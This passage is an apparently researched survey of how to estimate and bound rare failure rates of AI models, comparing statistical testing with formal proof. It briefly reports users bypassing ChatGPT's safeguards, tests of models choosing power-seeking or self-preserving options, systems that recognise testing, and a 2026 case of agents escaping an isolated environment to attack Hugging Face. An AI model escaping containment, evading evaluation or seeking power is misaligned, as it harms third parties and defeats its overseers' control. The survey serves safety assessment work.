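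If a tester draws a new prompt from real use for each test and samples one answer to it, the tests cover both sources of chance, and the usual formula applies directly to p. Most of the research below covers only one source, either by fixing the prompt or by making the model always choose its most probable answer.

A service that answers a billion queries a day would fail 1,000 times a day at a failure rate of 10⁻⁶. To average less than one failure a day, it would need a rate below 10⁻⁹, and showing that takes three billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of the service's entire traffic. The same ratio holds for any period, so showing that a model fails less than once a year on average takes about three years' worth of traffic without a failure.

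### What a clean benchmark shows

Developers commonly test for harmful answers with a fixed set of prompts. Kaur asks how much a result with no harmful answers should change an observer's mind. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, p and half of p. After n independent prompts without a harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, this gives the following results for an observer who began by considering both rates equally likely.

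| Rates compared | Odds of the higher rate multiplied by | Probability of the higher rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% and almost no evidence against 0.01%.

Suppose the test compares two failure rates, one twice the other. If the higher rate is 1%, about five of the 520 answers should be harmful, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. If the higher rate is 0.01%, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of that rate, whereas a clean result lowers them by less than 3%. When the higher rate is about 0.13%, the two results change the odds by the same factor in opposite directions.

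Kaur also calculates the limit for much larger benchmarks. If a developer can afford at most 100,000 prompts, and a clean result has to halve the odds of the higher rate, the benchmark is useful only for harm rates above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. This criterion is lenient, since a model with exactly that rate would pass all 100,000 prompts 25% of the time. For that chance to fall to 5%, the rate would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about cost, however, and with ten million independent prompts the limit would fall to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

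Existing benchmarks are far smaller. The largest of the eight evaluation suites Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. The table shows what a result with no failures would mean for five of the suites.

| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
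| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to certify a failure rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to certify a rate below 0.1%. The suites are also too small to compare models reliably. If a new version of a model halves a harm rate of 1%, a test with AdvBench would detect the improvement 23% of the time, and one with SafetyBench 59% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each version.

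These figures depend only on the number of prompts and on assumed harm rates, so they can't be used to rank the suites by quality. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither measures harmful answers directly.

The upper bounds are guarantees if the prompts are independent and the scoring is correct, but only for prompts like those in the benchmark. The scoring rule also defines what counts as a failure. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the failure rate, which makes the rate easier to measure but changes what it means.

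Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials. Suppose an expert team would get harmful answers from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts in Kaur's example, where the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. Three independent failed attempts reduce the odds by a factor of 729.

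Here a whole campaign counts as one trial, no matter how many prompts the team writes, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. The 90% and 10% are invented for illustration. To measure the actual figure in place of the 90%, a developer would need a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never publish such a figure. The result is about whether the model is unsafe in the sense the team tested, and does not bound its failure rate per query.

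### Rare outputs over random prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a random prompt would lead a model to produce one particular token, when that rate was too low for a benchmark to detect. They had the model always choose its most probable next token, so its output depended only on the prompt.

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, including English words in random order and fragments of Python code that ended with a colon. They chose the token at each position independently of the others. For each model and kind of prompt, they ran 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion) to find the true rate at which the model output each token, then picked 256 target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use the equivalent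 of only 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536, so plain sampling would almost always have found nothing.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. One samples each position separately, favoring tokens that raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination. The remaining two methods don't search for a prompt that produces the target. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits the network's internal state for each prompt into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. With this method, 65,536 real states would give 4.3 billion artificial ones, which are realistic only if the two parts are independent.

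Both importance sampling methods did better than recombination, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve hardly improved on guessing the same rate for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that changes each position separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

Nobody had to judge harm, because a token either is the target or is not. This made the experiment precise, but producing a particular token is unlike the failures that worry developers. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that a simple filter could block a specific token, while real harm usually involves long answers or actions. The post also says that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than the two tested. ARC did not try them because it is more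 interested in methods that need no example of a failure. The post's example is a network that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Importance sampling fails there because nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

All four methods produce estimates. If importance sampling finds no prompt that leads to the target, its estimate is zero, with no bound on the error. The reference rates are uncertain too. A token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference rate has a typical error of almost 50%.

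### How to score an estimate of a very small number

Wu and Hilton's ranking depends partly on how they scored the methods. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, their penalty was

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives 1.4. An estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. In practice nobody would know the true rates, which are what the methods are meant to estimate.

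Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the penalty with one that needs no such adjustment:

∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the formula penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula matches Wu and Hilton's. For every α, the penalty is lowest when the estimate equals the true rate, which is what "proper" means in the title. The researchers also weight the results so that the same relative error counts about equally for common and rare tokens.

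They then added a method based on adaptive splitting, the technique that Webb and colleagues had used on images. One token cannot change gradually into another, so the new method takes small steps through the network's internal states instead of through text. It measures progress by the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the target appears when this difference reaches zero.

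On Wu and Hilton's models and prompts, the ranking of the methods depended on how errors were penalized. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and performed about as well as recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. The two importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, a problem that the earlier adjustment had partly hidden.

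A developer looking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the failure rate. But recombination doesn't give a proven upper bound, since there is no limit on how far it can underestimate. Splitting has its own risk because it moves through a mathematical distribution fitted to a sample of the states that real prompts produce, not through those states themselves. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails of the distribution, which more steps would not have corrected.

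### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied the other source of chance, the randomness in a model's answers. They fixed the prompt and asked how often the answer would be harmful. They first gave five models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. A separate language model judged the answers.

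| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model picks its most probable tokens | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request therefore misses many requests that occasionally get a harmful answer. However, the right-hand column is sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that never get a harmful answer would appear to get at least one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B shows that the judge's error rate on that model's answers is well below this, but the rate could be higher for models that write in a different style.

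Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) from 500 answers. If plain sampling produced 500 answers and all were harmless, it would show only that the rate is below 0.6%.

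The comparison does not extend to much lower rates. At 10⁻⁴, the 10,000 reference answers contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference rate is very rough. Angell and colleagues report some estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², too low to confirm with any reference sample. As in the landing example with two wind directions, an estimate can also be far too low if the altered model rarely gives one kind of harmful answer that the original can give. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates carry no guarantee.

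An estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to the failure rate for another. When another language model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to get around the safety training, the estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 0.0001% to 19% in the worst of the 25 versions.

To cover a range of prompts, Angell and colleagues estimated the share F(τ) of prompts whose rate is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution, then

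P(at least one has a rate above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Predictions based on 30% of the reworded requests were close to the worst rates in the other 70%. This is an easy version of the problem because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split puts versions of the same request in both.

### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) reached much lower rates by choosing events whose true rates they could calculate. They too fixed the prompt and let the answer vary. In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens.

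For such an event, a run is informative even if the token never appears. At each position, the model's own probabilities show how likely the token was to come next. The researchers add up these probabilities until the token first appears or the answer ends:

sum over positions of P(next token is the target, given the text so far).

The average of this sum over ordinary runs equals the true rate exactly. For the rarest events in 50-token answers, this average gave reference values with an estimated error below 1%.

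The method under test did not use this shortcut. It gradually trains an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. It then draws new answers from the copy and reweights them. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, it can start without examples of the event, but it needs a signal to guide the training.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and on a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. They measured how many answers each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. For events with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token answers from GPT-2 Small, the new method needed about 1,100 answers and plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the new method took about 950 times less computing time. With only 128 answers after training, 95%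 of the new method's estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events, with rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true rate.

The advantage was smaller when several words had to appear together. For three words in a given order, the method used 35 times less compute than plain sampling at a rate of about 10⁻⁶, but at 10⁻⁴ the training used more compute than it saved. Errors were generally larger on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 Small.

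These are the best-checked estimates at such low rates, but none of the events tested required judging whether an answer was harmful. Apart from the word tests, the only event was a simple word-counting program rating an answer as profane. For single words, summing the probabilities already gives a precise answer without an altered model. The method would be more useful for events that have no such formula, but nobody can check its estimates in the same way for those events. Yang and colleagues warn that steady weights among the sampled answers do not show that the altered model covers every way the event can occur. The results are therefore estimates, each for a single prompt.

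### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Developers usually want to know how a model will behave on far more prompts than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this by extrapolating from the prompts with the highest failure rates in a small test. It defines Q(n) as the failure rate that one prompt in n exceeds, and assumes that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

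Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a rate above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁴. For these rates Q, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold step, it reaches 6.1 for one prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to rates of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The developer would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although no prompt in the test had a rate close to that. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest rates instead of using two points.

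The assumption comes from extreme value theory. It holds for a broad class of distributions when n is large enough, but a developer cannot be sure that a test of 1,000 prompts is large enough.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a language model to write 100,000 requests for each substance. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the model under test would produce one fixed sentence, or one revealing keyword within it. This probability is quick to compute, but it leaves out other harmful answers, and a keyword does not show that the instructions would work.

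The forecasts used tests with 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to predict the highest rate among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the results.

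They also forecast the chance that at least one answer would be harmful if each prompt got a single answer. With rates r₁ to rₙ, this is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ),

which can be high even if every individual rate is low. Forecasts from 1,000 requests had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the keyword anywhere in the text. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts. In another experiment, they varied a developer's standing instructions to a model and measured how often it chose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by five percentage points on average, although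 a model may act differently outside a multiple-choice test.

The forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption, as do users who find new applications for it. A larger deployment also requires a longer extrapolation. The experiments mostly covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries would require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

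## Is proof worth having only where failures are too rare to sample?

The costs of testing and proof suggest a simple argument.

1. Testing can bound any failure rate that is high enough to sample, and the tester knows in advance how many tests this takes.
2. A decision to deploy a component requires only such a bound. The failure rate has to be below the tolerance, but it doesn't have to be zero.
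3. Proof therefore adds something only where the tolerance is too low for testing to reach.

The argument that proof is worth having only where failures are too rare to sample can be called the "rarity argument". Nobody appears to have defended all of it in print. Its premises come from several papers, some of which also describe uses for proof.

The point at which failures become too rare to sample depends on how long each test takes. If a network runs in a millisecond, a day of tests without a failure on one processor can show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per run. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop for a year without a failure can only show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

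### Support for the premises

Webb and colleagues come closest to stating both premises. They consider full formal verification neither necessary nor realistic for many, perhaps most, applications, and note that some risk is acceptable in most practical applications. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Developers will almost certainly fail to train one that is perfectly robust, and if they succeeded, it would probably be too large to verify. The manufacturer still needs to know how robust the network is to decide whether to sell the car. Baluta and colleagues likewise write that for many uses it is enough to know that the chance of failure is small.

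In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that correctness should be probabilistic for neural networks. Training is partly random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input. They think it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs. They consider it unnecessary to check every input, but they expect plain sampling to take too many tests when violations are rare. They want to reduce that number with symbolic analysis, which reasons about whole sets of inputs at once.

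*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a development process with a similar order of work. Engineers first look for wrong decisions and for decisions whose explanations conflict with human perception, and they start formal verification only if they find neither. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect model exists for any real-world task, because failures are so easy to find, and they aim for statistical guarantees instead.

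Rare failures also make it impossible to prove that a property always holds. Marzari and colleagues point out that relying on formal verification alone can be too conservative when violations are rare. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁹ and the true failure rate is 10⁻¹². The network is good enough, but testing cannot practically show this, and nobody can prove that the property always holds, because it sometimes fails. The developer then needs a proved bound on the failure rate, which is available only for small networks with a known input distribution.

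### Proving a risk threshold

He, Fan and colleagues argue in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) that developers should stop trying to prove that AI systems controlling physical machines, such as cars and robots, are safe in every scenario. They propose that developers instead prove that the failure rate in real use is below a threshold, and then lower the threshold step by step. They cite thresholds of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. A robot that handles 30,000 items without a failure meets the first threshold at 95% confidence, but meeting the second takes three billion flight hours without a failure.

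He and colleagues do not abandon exhaustive proof. They divide the scenarios into a set Ω, where a verifier proves that no failure can occur, and the rest, where the tester needs a statistical bound:

no failure for any x in Ω, and P(x is outside Ω and the system fails) < θ.

Suppose that 99.9% of real scenarios fall in Ω and that θ is 10⁻⁶. The tester still has to draw three million scenarios, but only about 3,000 of them fall outside Ω and need a simulation. At one minute each, the simulations take about two days instead of almost six years. This saving depends on being able to check quickly whether a scenario is in Ω. Proof is useful here even though testing alone could reach the tolerance, so the rarity argument's conclusion is too strong.

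He and colleagues also show what a bound for real use requires. Four quantities must add up to less than θ:

- the observed failure rate
- the sampling error
- the error from differences between the simulated machine and the real one
- the error from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones.

More tests reduce only the sampling error. For a θ of 10⁻⁶, the two simulation errors must total less than one in a million, and they are hard to calculate, according to He and colleagues. The rarity argument's first premise therefore holds for the distribution the tests come from, but for real use, nobody knows in advance how much testing a bound will require.

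*Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) argues for proof covering the whole input domain because safety claims based on sampling "fall apart" if the sampling distribution is slightly wrong. That is too pessimistic if no input is more than M times as likely in use as in the tests, because the failure rate in use is then at most M times the rate under the test distribution, though testers seldom know M.

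### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary who can find a rare failure can trigger it at will, so a low failure rate on random inputs offers little protection. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. Users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it in detail over several months.

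Testing can still handle an adversary with few options. He and colleagues assign probabilities to conditions that don't depend on the system, such as the weather. For people who react to the system, they assume the worst behaviour that the law and knowledge of the field allow. The failure rate is then the highest one over the adversary's options:

p = max over a of P(failure, given that the adversary chooses a).

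If there are K options, the tester can run a separate series of tests for each and divide δ among them, which takes

K · ln(K/δ) / θ

tests without a failure. For 100 possible manoeuvres by another driver, a tolerance of 0.001 and 95% confidence, this comes to 760,000 tests. An attacker who can alter every pixel of a picture has far too many options for this method. In that case a developer needs a proof or a statistical guarantee that covers every small change, such as randomised smoothing, and this is true whether or not failures on random inputs are rare.

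### When a single failure is intolerable

*HCC+* (2026), a paper on bounding errors in the attention step of transformers, recommends worst-case guarantees for any setting in which "a failure rate, however small, is unacceptable". In practice, an owner who cannot tolerate a failure usually wants the chance of even one failure during the component's whole life to be very small. If that chance may be at most r and the component runs N times, the tolerance per run is about r/N, and the number of clean tests at 95% confidence is

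3 / (r/N) = 3N/r.

For r = 1%, the tester needs about 300 times as many test runs as the component will make in its lifetime. That means about 300 simulated landings for a landing program that one spacecraft will use once, and about three trillion tests for a component that runs ten billion times across a fleet. Whether proof is necessary therefore depends on how often the component runs and how much faster the tests are than real use, as well as on whether a failure would be intolerable.

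An owner might instead reject any positive failure rate. A proof still leaves some doubt, but that doubt stays the same however often the component runs, whereas with a positive failure rate the chance of at least one failure grows with use.

### Proofs that cost little

A proof about an ACAS Xu network can be worth having even where testing to a tolerance of 0.001 would be enough. A typical proof takes about two seconds, which is thousands of times longer than the testing but negligible next to the work of writing down the property, which an engineer must do for either method. The proof also remains valid if traffic patterns change or another operator uses the network in different airspace, as long as the inputs stay within the set it covers, whereas a statistical bound would need new tests.

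The second premise is only about the minimum that a decision requires. One can conclude that proof adds nothing only by also assuming that nobody benefits from more than that minimum. It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that, where testing can reach the tolerance, proof is worth having only if the extra information justifies the extra work. The information does justify the work for many small networks, but not for most large ones.

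### A system of 1,000 components

Guarantees about components also need to be useful in reasoning about the whole system. *Science of Safe AI* says probabilistic guarantees are difficult to use this way, especially in systems that mix AI with traditional software.

Suppose a system has 1,000 components, uses each of them once per operation and fails if any of them fails. If each has a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁶, then

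P(system fails) ≤ 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻³.

This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. At one operation per second, a failure rate of 10⁻³ means a failure about every 17 minutes on average.

The chances of error add up in the same way. If each supplier issues a certificate at 95% confidence, up to 50 of the 1,000 certificates may be wrong on average. For 95% confidence in all 1,000 together, each supplier has to use δ = 0.05/1,000, which raises the number of tests from 3/θ to 9.9/θ.

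Much of this loss comes from combining certificates instead of test records. If every component passes n independent tests, the probability of that happening is at most

exp(−n · (sum of the components' failure rates)).

If no test fails, the sum of the failure rates is therefore at most 3/n at 95% confidence, and the system's failure rate cannot exceed that sum.

| Evidence | Clean tests per component | Bound on the system at 95% |
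|---|---|---|
| Separate certificates for 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 million | 10⁻³ |
| Separate certificates for 10⁻⁹ | 9.9 billion | 10⁻⁶ |
| Pooled test records | 3 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| Runs of the whole system | 3 million | 10⁻⁶ |

Pooling works only if each component is tested on the inputs it will receive inside the system. A supplier who sells the same component to many customers can't know what those inputs will be. The bound is also weaker if a component fails a test.

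Even when the upper bound on a system's failure rate is low, the chance of a failure grows with use. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per operation, a million independent operations have a 63% chance of including at least one failure.

Universal guarantees don't weaken in this way. If each component's proof covers every input that the previous component can produce, the guarantee holds for the whole chain and for any number of operations. But the proved ranges may grow along the chain. If each of ten components adds 5% to the width of the range it passes on, the final range is 63% wider than necessary, and the last proof may fail because of inputs that never occur. Another obstacle, mentioned by Dalrymple and colleagues, is that some AI components have no formal specification.

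Doubts about the proofs also add up across components. John Rushby suggested a probability of 10⁻⁴ that a property is wrongly formalised and 10⁻⁴ that there is a gap between the proof and the running program. With 1,000 components, the probability that at least one has such a fault could be as high as 20%. A fault in a shared verifier could invalidate all the proofs at once, although checking that verifier once would also benefit all of them.

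Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using redundant components to lower the combined failure rate, but this depends on the components failing independently, which testers can rarely establish at such low rates.

### Two proposals for much wider use of proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that society control very capable AI through mathematical proof. In their plan, neural networks help to discover algorithms, and AI then turns these into ordinary software that comes with a proof of compliance. Hardware would run only software with such a proof. They expect the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because their inner workings look too messy to verify.

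They expect hostile AI systems to search for weaknesses and very probably to find them wherever no proof rules them out, so their case for proof has little to do with how often random inputs cause failures. No system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and checking a finished proof takes little computation. However, a system may be safe even if no one has proved it.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more flexible scheme called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, and ask for level 8 or higher. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a proof that the probability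 is zero is a special case.

They accept testing as evidence where conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That record gives only 63% confidence in the claim, and 95% confidence would take three million miles without an intervention. They argue that testing is inadequate for more dangerous systems because inputs change over time, adversaries may search better than testers, and a system may recognise that it is being tested.

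Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Both rates are high enough to measure by counting collapses. The theory was valuable because it helped engineers build better bridges. The rarity argument omits this benefit because it covers only proof used to certify a finished product.

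### Whether proofs cover the failures people fear

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) raises the opposite challenge to the rarity argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that proof may not help even where failures are too rare to sample. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program that tests software on randomly generated inputs, and supports formal verification as one method among several.

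Even a language model with only a few billion parameters is still far too large to verify, although LipNeXt shows that developers can design an image network of two billion parameters to allow proofs of local robustness. A proof about exact real numbers can apply to a program that rounds if it leaves a margin for rounding error, so the objection that such proofs are irrelevant is too strong.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality closely enough, and would rather spend that effort examining the threats directly. The example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that predicting whether an arbitrary sequence is harmful to people would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

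Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a narrower property, that a machine cannot make certain specified pathogens. This is much easier to state and prove, but it does not protect against a harmful sequence that nobody has specified. Tegmark and Omohundro include an AI system that designs such sequences among the dangers they describe.

Andrew Dickson has made a similar case, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers in defense of the guaranteed-safe approach. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its code, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed. Dickson concludes that proofs will apply at best to simplified and uncertain models of the world, and thinks it would be more reasonable to use formal models to make rough estimates of failure rates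 than to promise a rate of zero.

The reply calls this a false choice, because a proof can also put an upper limit on a probability. It adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A monitor can also watch the running system and switch to a simpler backup when its observations don't match the model.

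This answers the complaint about exactness, but someone still has to find out whether the temperature really stays below 50 degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the remaining doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a world model has a probability ε = 10⁻⁶ of being wrong at each step, a proof that relies on it holds with probability 99.9% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over a million. The guarantee weakens with use just as a statistical bound does. Unless ε comes from established physics, it has to be supported by observation, and a proof about a physical system is then no stronger than the tests of its world model.

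### The claim that testing cannot assure safety

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, reject the second premise of the rarity argument. They define a program as safe if no input makes it do something forbidden. One exploit refutes a claim of safety, but passing tests establishes it only if the tests cover every case. They call a statement "assured" only if a derivation of it is available, so assurance has no degrees.

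The main example is a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI was running AI agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped through the registry that supplied software packages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but the agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses.

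The logic is correct, but it doesn't refute the rarity argument, which assumes that tests can justify a decision without establishing a universal claim. Kang and Kim exclude that possibility by definition. Their use of Turing's theorem is also limited, because the theorem only rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones. In exact arithmetic, a procedure does exist for deciding whether a ReLU network satisfies a linear property over a bounded set of inputs, though it may take too long.

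The breach is better evidence than the definition. The agents were searching for weaknesses, so the share of random inputs that would have broken the isolation did not matter.

The same example also supports Hatfield-Dodds. Kang and Kim explain that a proof leaves risk in the verifier, the consistency of the underlying theory, the definitions, and the match between the model and the deployed system. OpenAI's tests treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but agents could also make the real registry send requests from the server. Kang and Kim conclude that the agents would have escaped even with a valid proof about the tested model.

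### Disagreements about cost and about purpose

Experiments can settle some of these disputes. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that conventional software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, while Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to write such software together with its proofs. Part of their prediction has come true. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, many with versions for the proof checker Lean. The release shows that AI can now find difficult proofs in large numbers, but not that it can write an accurate world model or that verified software can replace a network that recognises pedestrians. Experiments can also measure how large a network verifiers can handle and how accurate simulators are, and the answers change from year to year.

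Even if researchers agreed on the costs, they would still disagree about what assurance is for and what standard it must meet. Webb and colleagues want to help a manufacturer decide whether a product is good enough for ordinary use, so they need a failure rate. Tegmark and Omohundro want to stop an intelligent opponent, against whom an average over random inputs offers little assurance. Kang and Kim reserve the word "assured" for claims with a proof, while Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proved limit on the probability of harm.

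The DNA machine involves both kinds of dispute. One is the biological question of whether anyone can predict harm from an arbitrary sequence. The other is whether a machine that provably refuses to make any pathogen on a fixed list is safe enough, which depends on whether the guarantee has to stop only people who copy a known pathogen or also those who can design a new one.
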